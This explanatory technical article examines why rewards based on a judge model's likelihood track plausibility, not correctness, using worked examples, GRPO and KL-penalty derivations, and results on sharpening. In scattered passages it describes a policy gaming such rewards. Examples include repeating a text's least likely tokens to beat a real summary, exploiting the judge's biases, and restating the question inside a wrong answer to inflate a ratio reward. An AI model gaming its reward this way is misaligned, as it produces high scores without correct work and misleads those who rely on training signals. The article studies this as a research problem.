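# Plausibility versus correctness when rewards come from a judge model's likelihood

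## How a judge model's probability becomes a reward

A language model can learn from rewards. It writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more common. The scores usually come from people, from a model trained on people's preferences, or from an automatic check such as a test suite for code. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed taking them from a second language model instead. The training program reads the probability that this model gives to the text of the answer, and a higher probability earns a larger reward. The second model isn't asked for an opinion and doesn't write anything.

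The model being trained is the *policy*. The second model is the *judge*, which some papers call the verifier although it does not verify answers, and the reward is a *judge-likelihood reward*. The judge's probability measures how expected a text is. Anyone who trains on it assumes that expected answers are mostly correct, or at least good.

### From tokens to the likelihood of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) expect the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" to be followed by "blue", "green" or "clear", and probably not by "refrigerator".

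To get the probability of a whole text, multiply. If x is the prompt and y is a text of T tokens, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t. This product is the *likelihood* of the text. Products of many numbers below one shrink very fast, so people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. That sum is the *log-likelihood*. It is never above zero, and the closer it comes to zero, the more expected the text. With the sign flipped it becomes the *surprisal*: high surprisal means unexpected text.

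Take the prompt "How many legs does an ant have?" and the answer "Ants have six legs." Here are some made-up probabilities from a judge, with their natural logarithms:

| Token | Ants | have | six | legs | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm | −0.69 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.69 |

The likelihood is 0.162 and the log-likelihood is −1.82. Averaged over the five tokens, that makes −0.36 per token.

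Now suppose the policy had continued, writing "Ants have six legs, like all insects," and the judge gave the comma a probability of 0.4, "like" 0.8, and each of the last three tokens 0.9. The sum falls to −2.58, but the average rises to −0.29. A reward based on the sum therefore ranks the short answer first, while one based on the average ranks the long answer first, though both are correct. An extra token can never raise the sum, but a run of predictable tokens raises the average. Anyone who builds such a reward has to choose between the two, and that choice can change the ranking for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are true.

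*Cross-entropy* is the average surprisal of one model's text under another model. Here, it can be estimated by averaging the judge's surprisal over many answers drawn from the policy. Many papers also use the word for the surprisal of a single text. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the surprisal per token. For the short answer it is about 1.44, the value it would have if each token were one of 1.44 equally likely options.

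### Reinforcement learning on text

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to update the policy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the basic loop, which is to generate responses, assign rewards, and update the model to favour the responses with higher rewards. For each sampled answer, the update takes the direction in parameter space that would make that answer more likely and weights it by the answer's reward. This procedure is the same whatever the source of the reward. The same paper runs it with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness.

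The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the algorithms in use. The most relevant here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy samples several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less so. Suppose the group consists of the two answers above plus "Ants have eight legs.", where the judge gives "eight" a probability of 0.04. The summed scores are −1.82, −2.58 and −4.93, and their average is −3.11. The two correct answers are 1.29 and 0.53 above the average and the wrong one is 1.82 below it, so the policy becomes more likely to answer that ants have six legs.

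Lambert sums up GRPO as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. When the reward is a judge model's likelihood, answers are instead marked by how probable the judge finds them. Even if every answer in a group is wrong, at least one still scores above the group's average, and training makes that answer more probable.

Many training runs add a brake. The *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians) charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The quantity to maximise becomes

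$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

with π for the policy, r for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty. To estimate it, the program samples answers from the policy, scores them under both models and subtracts.

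The penalty is becoming less common. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course that the makers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out. His own team tried a small penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. Training collapses became less severe, but the reward was lower, and the team set β to zero. Part of his explanation is that rewards from real checks are much harder to over-optimise, meaning to push until the score rises while quality falls. A judge's likelihood isn't a real check, so this reason for dropping the penalty doesn't apply to it.

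### Four rewards for one question

Several rewards in the literature involve likelihoods and are easy to confuse. Suppose the policy answers the ant question again, but writes a line of reasoning first ("Ants are insects, and insects have three pairs of legs").

A judge-likelihood reward uses the probability that a separate frozen model assigns to what the policy wrote. The policy can also supply the probabilities itself, which gives it a higher reward for answers it was already confident in. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards intrinsic. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists some related rewards that also do not need a known answer, such as a majority vote over the policy's own samples.

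A *reference-likelihood reward* needs a known answer, here "six". In *GeneralThinker* (2026), the program keeps the policy's reasoning, replaces the policy's answer with the known one, and computes the probability the policy assigns to it. The reward therefore scores text the policy did not choose. For the last type, the *outcome-verified reward*, a program extracts the final answer, compares it with the key, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

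The differences show best when the policy gets the question wrong. Suppose it reasons its way, with great confidence, to eight legs:

| Reward | What gets the score | Where the score comes from | Needs a known answer or a checker | Result for a confident "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-likelihood | The policy's answer | The judge's probabilities | No | Low, if the judge expects "six" |
| Policy's own likelihood | The policy's answer | The policy's probabilities | No | High |
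| Reference-likelihood | The known answer, "six" | Usually the policy's probabilities | Yes | Low, since the reasoning points away from "six" |
| Outcome-verified | The policy's final answer | A comparison with the key | Yes | 0 |

In the two rows that need a known answer or a checker, that answer or checker ties the reward to six legs, whatever the models expect. In the first row, only the judge's training does this, so a judge that had learned that ants have eight legs would give "eight" a high score. A separate judge still has an advantage over the policy's own confidence, because the two models may make different mistakes.

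### Cross-Entropy Games and cross-model entropy

*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) gives the broadest version of the idea. It distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. A model's *explicit knowledge* is what people can get by asking it. For example, if it is asked how many legs an ant has, most sampled answers will involve a 6. Its *implicit knowledge* is everything that an algorithm could compute from the model's probabilities. No current model can correctly state its own surprisal for the sentence "what is your name?", but the number can be computed directly from its weights. The gap between the two kinds can be enormous. A model that recognises legal chess moves has perfect play in its implicit knowledge, because a search through the tree of moves would in principle find it, but no such model plays perfectly. This use of "knowledge" is broader than the usual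 one, because it includes whatever follows from the model's errors.

Cross-Entropy Games, or Xent Games, are meant to exploit the gap. A game is a short program in which one or more players write strings of text. A judge model then scores strings with xent(s|t), its surprisal at string s after string t. Rewards are sums of these terms with plus or minus signs, and constraints on the players' moves take the same form. The simplest example is the reverse-prompt game, in which the program loads a text s, the player writes a short text t, and the reward is −xent(s|t). A good t works like a summary of s. Hongler and Emil derive the whole family from this game and a few rules for combining games. They also point out that if s contains rare word combinations, repeating some of its least likely tokens can earn a higher reward than actually summarizing it.

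In the reverse-prompt game, the judge scores a given text, and the player's words are only the context. The judge-likelihood reward, −xent(answer|question), swaps these roles, so the judge scores the player's answer with the question as context.

Hongler and Emil mostly had benchmarks in mind for their games. The follow-up, *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), turns the games into a training curriculum. A sampler proposes new games, and the curriculum takes the one with the highest (qd + bp)/l. Here q is how much the new game improves play on the old ones, d is how much it adds that the old ones lack, b is how much it helps on outside benchmarks, p is the weight of those benchmarks, and l is the length of the game's code. In the basic set-up, the judges stay frozen.

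Direct access to probabilities matters so much because estimating a text's likelihood from samples alone means sampling until the text appears, which takes on the order of 1/P samples, where P is the text's probability. That is about six samples for the ant answer, but roughly 10³¹ for a 200-token answer with a typical probability of 0.7 per token.

Hongler and colleagues raise the worry that a player could learn to exploit the judge's biases and skip the task. They conjecture that a game that is too easy to cheat at will teach nothing that transfers to other games, so the selection step will drop it. Even if they are right, this protects only a curriculum with many games to choose from. Someone who trains on a single judge-likelihood reward has no such filter.

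Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) built that simpler case in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. They replaced the usual reward in GRPO with the judge's log-probabilities, using a judge from a different model family than most of the policies. The training improved the ratings of several small models. The reward has two forms. The first gives each answer a single number, its average log-probability per token. The second, which they used in their experiments, gives each token its own reward and compares it with the rewards for tokens at the same position in the other sampled answers. This comparison is rough because two answers may be on quite different subjects by the thirtieth token, and Gorbett and Shirazi describe the token-level form as a heuristic.

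Different model families split text into different tokens, so the program reassigns the judge's log-probabilities to the policy's tokens. Suppose the policy splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the judge splits it into "unhappi" and "ness". The program divides the judge's log-probability for "unhappi" by letter count, giving two sevenths to "un" and five sevenths to "happiness". The total log-probability stays the same. The training objective includes a KL penalty, but its coefficient β is zero in the listed settings.

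This reward is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It needs no labels, so Gorbett and Shirazi could use 5,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with rated answers, without the ratings. Outcome-verified rewards work where a program can check the result, mainly in mathematics and code, and a majority vote needs questions with one standard answer. A judge model can also assign a probability to writing that has no single correct answer, such as a condolence letter.

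Scoring an answer this way also takes little compute. A model needs one forward pass per token to write an answer, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can score a finished answer in a single pass because all the tokens are already there. The main extra requirement is memory for a second model, and these runs fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics card.

A judge's likelihood also gives a denser signal than a pass/fail test. When all eight sampled answers to a hard problem fail a test, every reward is 0 and equals the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A likelihood will nearly always give the eight answers different scores. It can also score individual tokens and, as Hongler and colleagues add, even an unfinished answer. But Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge among their limitations that the reward tracks how unsurprising an answer is to the judge, which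 is different from whether it is correct.

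## Why the probability of a text is not the probability that it is true

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large collection of text, fits the model to what people write. What people write depends on the facts, but also on what they believe, what they think worth mentioning, how they like to phrase things and what they want from the reader. A judge model's likelihood therefore estimates how often similar text follows similar prompts. The probability that the text's assertion is true, its *claim probability*, is a separate quantity. The two may agree, but anyone who uses the likelihood as a reward needs a reason to expect agreement in the case at hand.

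### What the judge learned to predict

The first premise is close to a description of pretraining, which adjusts the model to lower its average surprisal on the training text. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the distribution that the text came from.

Given the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a language model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who gives a model this prompt is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. The same is true of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", where "the Shire" is a good reply, and of "Twinkle twinkle", which is followed by "little star". A judge model can give all three continuations a probability near one, although the first states a fact about the world, the second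 states a fact about a novel, and the third is just how the rhyme goes.

The argument against likelihood doesn't assume that language models are merely next-word predictors. Some readers attributed that view to Shanahan, who rejects this reading in a later note (Shanahan, 2024). A model may well hold information about which statements are true. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports a linear structure in models' internal representations of true and false statements, and uses nonfactual texts to check that this structure isn't just the difference between probable and improbable text. In some of its datasets, probable text and true text were strongly anti-correlated. One of its true statements is that the Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe", which hardly anyone has a reason to write. A judge-likelihood reward uses only the judge's output probabilities, so any other information the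 judge holds about truth affects the reward only to the extent that it changes those probabilities.

A better objection is that most models people use have had post-training, meaning further training on instructions, human preferences or checked answers. Shanahan thinks this changes the question only slightly, to which words are likely to come next given that raters would approve of them. He wrote that before reinforcement learning on checked answers became common, and "slightly" probably understates the change for a model with a lot of such training.

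Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, give a more useful account, which separates three distributions. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time:

- The *completion distribution* describes how people's sentences about the toss continue. It may favour heads by more than 60%, because people write "heads" more often than "tails" in general.
- The *event distribution* describes the coin, and gives heads 0.6.
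- The *response distribution* describes the answers of someone who has to guess the toss and wants to be right as often as possible. That person should say heads every time, so heads gets a probability of 1.

Pretraining targets the completion distribution, and post-training targets the response distribution. Neither targets the event distribution, which gives the probability that a claim is true. Post-training still partly helps a judge, which should rank the true answer first whenever its best guess is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also notes that post-training reduces some errors that models copy from their training data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But a probability of 0.99 from a post-trained judge no longer means that it is right 99% of the time, and when its best guess is wrong, it gives the correct answer almost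 no probability.

### When common text is true text

The usual reply to the second premise is that most of what people write about facts is correct, so frequency is a decent guide to truth. Wagner and Abend state that the probability of a text equals the probability of the event it describes if every writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully, and there is only one way to word each outcome.

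Much factual writing nearly meets the first two parts of this condition. People who write down a country's capital usually know it. A model that hasn't learned the capital has to spread its probability over several cities, so its uncertainty about the next word is uncertainty about the fact.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, provide the strongest evidence for this reply. On trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models (models with pretraining only) that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, so among questions with 70% confidence, about 70% of the answers were right. They attribute this to the training loss. If a model were right only 60% of the time when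 its confidence was 70%, it could lower its loss by making all the strings in the largest group a little less probable, and pretraining probably already makes such easy improvements.

So a base model's probabilities are informative about whether a claim is true. But the calibrated probability is summed over every wording of an answer, while a judge-likelihood reward uses the probability of one wording. Calibration is also averaged over a dataset, so overconfidence on one topic can cancel out underconfidence on another. And it often fails when the model isn't a base model or doesn't answer immediately. Instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident, because their most common final answer was nearly always right but only slightly more common than the next.

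Frequency can understate an answer's probability of being true in another way too. Wagner and Abend point out that if 60% of many independent people give the same answer, and their mistakes are random noise, that answer is almost certainly right. But mistakes often aren't independent. In Wagner and Abend's example, a model that copies the spread of opinion on the shape of the Earth would say "flat" in about one conversation in ten, possibly with complete confidence, yet no one would conclude that the Earth has a 10% chance of being flat.

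Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth when the text contradicts itself. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to that solution and every error his generator could produce. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, and models of up to 3 billion parameters also stayed near 50%. With a consistent rule, the model's preference followed frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so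 in 90%. The correct solution did gain some probability over one false rule of a different design, which Krestnikov can't explain, and models trained on synthetic mathematics differ greatly from a modern judge. Still, the results suggest that the reply works best where people make different errors and worst where they make the same one.

Even training text without a single error wouldn't be enough. Kalai and colleagues prove this by turning a language model into a classifier that sorts plausible texts into valid ones and errors. Its test set is half valid text from the training distribution and half errors picked at random, and it accepts a text if the model's likelihood for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

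$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of errors in what the model writes, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the classifier's error rate, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. Birthdays show why the classifier fails. They follow no pattern, so for a person whose birthday never came up in training, the right date looks no more likely than the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models, since a system can also answer "I don't know". But the classifier in their proof accepts or rejects a text by its likelihood, which is also what a judge-likelihood reward is based on. On facts like these, the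 judge has nothing with which to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### One claim, many wordings

Even where the judge does favour the truth, its likelihood can favour a falsehood, because a claim can take many wordings. Let c be the claim that an answer y makes. If every text makes exactly one claim, the log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log P(c \mid x) + \log P(y \mid c, x)$$

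The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probability of expressing its claim in any wording and the log-probability of this particular wording given the claim. Only the first term has any connection with whether the claim is true.

Suppose a judge puts 0.7 on a true claim, spread evenly over ten wordings, and 0.3 on a false one, spread evenly over two:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
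| Probability of expressing the claim | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Number of wordings | 10 | 2 |
| Probability of each wording, given the claim | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of each sentence | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Log-likelihood of each sentence | −0.36 − 2.30 = −2.66 | −1.20 − 0.69 = −1.90 |

Every false sentence scores higher than every true one, even though the judge gives the true claim more than twice the probability of the false one. If a policy samples ten answers in the same proportions, seven true and three false, the average score is −2.43. The true answers score 0.23 below this average and the false ones 0.53 above it, so a GRPO update makes the true sentences less probable. If each claim's probability is spread evenly over its wordings, this happens whenever the ratio of the numbers of wordings (here 5) exceeds the ratio of the claims' probabilities (here 2.3).

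Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) and found it in multiple-choice tests. One question is about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't an option. The probability that goes to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so the model can choose "puddle" instead. In another example, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

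Competition between wordings can also help the truth, if the false claim has more wordings. When Krestnikov went from one false rule to two in his experiments, the smallest model's preference for the correct solution in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. He first took the rise as evidence about how models come to prefer the truth, but later withdrew that interpretation. The claim with fewer common wordings has the advantage, whether or not it is true.

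### Length, style and facts too obvious to write

Length also affects the second part of the sum, favouring short answers. In Krestnikov's experiments, solutions with a consistent false rule were on average only 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones. For the smallest model, the share of correct solutions was 43.5% overall but 46.7% on problems where all solutions had the same length. He originally attributed the shortfall from 50% to the simplicity of the false rules. Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of length, but then predictable filler raises the score, as in the ant example.

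Format and style also affect a text's probability, even when its claim stays the same. Shanahan observes that a base model may assign a low probability to a question and its answer when they run together on one line, and a much higher one when they are laid out like a script, with a speaker's name before each line, because public text contains many plays and film scripts.

People also leave out true statements that everyone knows, which researchers call *reporting bias*. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers take most commonsense facts for granted and discuss unusual events at length, so text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones. In the standard example, writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow but do mention it when one is green, and Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models lean towards calling bananas green. Because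 text has this bias, *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collects the true colours from people instead.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested language models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. However, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found that neither more data nor larger models gave models that combine text with images the skills they lacked in counting, negation, and spatial and temporal reasoning. People leave such information out of captions, writing "at the game today!" without counting the 37 people standing behind the field. Training data that spelled out the unstated information did help.

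How much reporting bias affects a judge depends heavily on the prompt. If the question is what colour bananas are, "yellow" is the natural answer and reporting bias hardly matters. It matters more in open-ended writing, where few writers would include a true but obvious sentence.

### The same dispute about grammar

Linguists have a similar debate about whether a model's probabilities reveal what it has learned about grammar. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but was extremely improbable when he coined it. Researchers therefore compare *minimal pairs*, a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one small way. Critics reply that if probability revealed grammaticality, some threshold would separate all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones, and researchers would not need to compare pairs.

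Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, defend minimal pairs with a decomposition much like the one above, in which a sentence's probability depends on how probable its message is and on whether it expresses that message grammatically. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because people write more about some male person than about someone called Cordelia. The older model GPT-2 even gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", probably because people seldom write about several moons. On 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, Hu and colleagues found, as their account predicts, that the difference in probability within a minimal pair correlates with the difference in how acceptable people judge the two sentences to be. They also confirmed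 the prediction that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are unrelated.

As with grammar, no fixed likelihood separates true answers from false ones. Minimal pairs help less with truth than they do with grammar. "Ants have six legs" and "Ants have eight legs" share nearly all their wording, so comparing their likelihoods removes most of the second part of the sum. But the difference that remains reflects how often people express each claim, whereas in a grammatical minimal pair the message cancels and the difference reflects grammaticality. A policy's sampled answers also aren't minimal pairs, since they differ in wording, length, style and content.

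### Two corrections for wording

The direct remedy is to add up the likelihoods of all the wordings of a claim. In the worked example, this recovers 0.7 for the true claim and 0.3 for the false one. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that an exact sum needs the full set of synonyms, which is rarely known. For an answer of several sentences, the set is too large to list. The practical substitute is the method of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which the judge writes many answers and another model groups them by meaning. The reward for the policy's answer could then be the share of the judge's answers that make the same claim. But the judge would have to write 50 answers per prompt, which loses the main practical attraction of a likelihood reward, that the judge can score a finished answer in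 a single pass. Most claims that the judge makes less than 2% of the time would also get a reward of zero. Even a perfect sum over wordings would give a false claim a reward of 0.7 if the judge put a probability of 0.7 on it.

Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing instead. They take the answer's likelihood after the question and divide it by its likelihood after a short neutral prompt:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

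For the question "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so a phrase like "whirlpool bath" is no longer penalized for being rare. The method is a version of *pointwise mutual information*, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On another science test, ARC Easy, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%, which Holtzman and colleagues attribute to the many stock phrases among the test's answers.

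To check that competing wordings were the cause, they reversed some questions and scored the same sentence after each possible reason. For the question of why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" originally had a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first was about 55 times more probable, although both are good answers. In the reversed version, the sentence saying that the bar closed scored about −12 after either reason.

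Dividing an answer's likelihood by its likelihood after a neutral prompt helps later models less. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options in the prompt often removes the competition between wordings, because the model then puts nearly all its probability on the listed ones. For models that do better when they see the options, dividing generally lowered accuracy. Dividing also penalises popular answers. If "water" is the answer to many questions, its likelihood is high even after the neutral prompt, which lowers its ratio.

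Using the ratio as a reward has another weakness, which multiple-choice tests can't reveal because their options are fixed. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is highest for the answer from which the question is easiest to guess, so a policy that writes its own answers can raise its reward by restating the question. "An ant has eight legs, which answers your question about how many legs an ant has" is wrong, but it can get a high ratio because it is much more probable after the question than after a neutral prompt. The ratio also doesn't correct for the judge's false beliefs. If the judge had learned that ants have eight legs, the question would raise the probability of "eight" far more than that of "six", and the wrong answer would still get the higher ratio.

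## What a policy converges to when it maximises the judge's likelihood

A single GRPO update makes some answers slightly more probable and others slightly less. Over thousands of updates, the policy moves towards the distribution with the highest expected reward. When the reward is a judge's likelihood, a few lines of algebra give that distribution, which depends heavily on the other terms in the training objective.

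In a simple example, a question has three possible answers: the truth, a common misconception and some other mistake. Each answer has only one possible wording, so differences in wording don't matter. The judge gives the answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Before training, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so it is right more often than the judge would be.

### The best policy is not a copy of the judge

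Let J be the judge's distribution. Adding and subtracting log π inside the expected reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log J(y \mid x)] = -H(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, J)$$

where H(π) is the policy's *entropy*, the average surprisal of its answers under the policy itself. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers, and zero when it always gives the same one. The KL divergence is zero only when the policy and the judge have the same distribution.

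Gorbett and Shirazi state this identity in an appendix and conclude that the reward moves the policy towards the judge. The divergence term does have that effect, but the entropy term favours less varied output. In the example, a copy of the judge has a divergence of zero and an entropy of 0.95, so its expected reward is −0.95. A policy that always gives the misconception has a divergence of 0.51 and an entropy of zero, so its expected reward is higher, at −0.51.

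Without a counterweight such as a KL penalty, the optimal policy for any judge gives only the judge's most probable answer, or any mixture of answers tied for first place. This is because the expected reward is an average of the answers' scores, which equals the highest score only if every answer the policy gives is top-scoring. The optimum is the same wherever the policy starts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse onto one outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

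Gorbett and Shirazi also compare their method to *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another. They mention MiniLLM, a distillation method that minimises the divergence from the policy to the judge. Minimising that divergence does make the policy copy the judge. A judge-likelihood reward has the same optimum only if something in training supplies the missing entropy, and their objective has no entropy bonus. They saw no collapse, but their runs were short.

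### Adding an entropy bonus

Suppose the objective also pays the policy for its entropy, with weight β. It then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log J(y \mid x)] + \beta H(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, J_{1/\beta}) + \beta \log Z, \qquad J_{1/\beta}(y \mid x) = \frac{J(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the sum of all the powers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, the best policy brings the divergence to zero, which means it equals the judge's distribution raised to the power 1/β. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, prove this with α in place of 1/β.

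The policy matches the judge's distribution only when β = 1. At β = 0.5 the policy squares the judge's probabilities and renormalises them, which in the example gives 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. At β = 0.25 it gives 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. A β above 1 flattens the distribution, but the misconception still has the highest probability.

Raising the likelihood to a power also makes the problem of competing wordings worse. In the earlier example, the judge put 0.7 on a true claim with ten equally likely wordings and 0.3 on a false claim with two. At β = 1 the policy states the true claim 70% of the time. At β = 0.5 this falls to 52%, and at β = 0.25 to 19%. So the policy can be wrong most of the time even if the judge puts most of its probability on the truth.

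### Adding a KL penalty

The more common counterweight is a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum for any reward r. Take the objective for one prompt, add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

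$$r(y) - \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1 \right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to π_ref(y) times the exponential of r(y)/β. If the reward is log J, then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, J(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

Here the starting point does matter, because it is also the reference model. At β = 0.5, the truth gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.020, the misconception 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144, and the other mistake 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Dividing by their sum gives the third row of this table:

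| Weight β of the KL penalty | Truth | Misconception | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.454 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.667 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.857 | 0.024 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.982 | 0.003 |

Before training, the policy gave the truth with probability 0.5, and its odds of giving the truth rather than the misconception were 1.25 to 1. Training multiplies these odds by the judge's factor, (0.2/0.6)^(1/β), which shrinks exponentially as 1/β grows. The truth therefore remains more likely than the misconception only if β is above about 4.9.

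*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could give. But this guarantees very little. At β = 0.25, the correct answer has a probability of 0.015, so a user would see it about once in 65 answers.

The formula also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which a real network can't. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with very simple policies, in which each token depends only on the one before. The reward was 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise, and β was 0.02. Nearly all the outputs became valid, but the policies collapsed onto few of the possible valid outputs. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), they ended up 0.70 away from the target distribution, although policies of the same kind could have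 come within 0.36. The table above may therefore understate how far a real policy collapses at small β.

### When raising the power helps

The same arithmetic helps a policy when its judge is right. If the judge had given 0.6 to the truth and 0.2 to each of the others, then at β = 0.5 the policy's probability of the truth would have risen from 0.5 to 0.90.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process *sharpening*. They study the case where the judge is the policy's own starting model. The judge and the reference are then the same, so the optimum is that model's distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out when sharpening raises accuracy. Let c(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let π_α be the sharpened distribution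 with exponent α. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\alpha}[c(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\alpha}\big(c(y), \log J(y \mid x)\big)$$

Accuracy on a prompt rises with α only while correct answers to that prompt have a higher log-likelihood, on average, than wrong ones. The same calculation applies to a separate judge with a reference model, where α = 1/β. In the running example, the covariance between correctness and log-likelihood starts at −0.22, so sharpening lowers accuracy from the beginning.

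Tomihari and Sato applied a sampling procedure that approximates the sharpened distribution without training, using an exponent of 4, to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 50.8% to 71.4%. They ran the same procedure on a model with random weights, whose likelihoods are unrelated to mathematics. Its outputs also became more likely under that model, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

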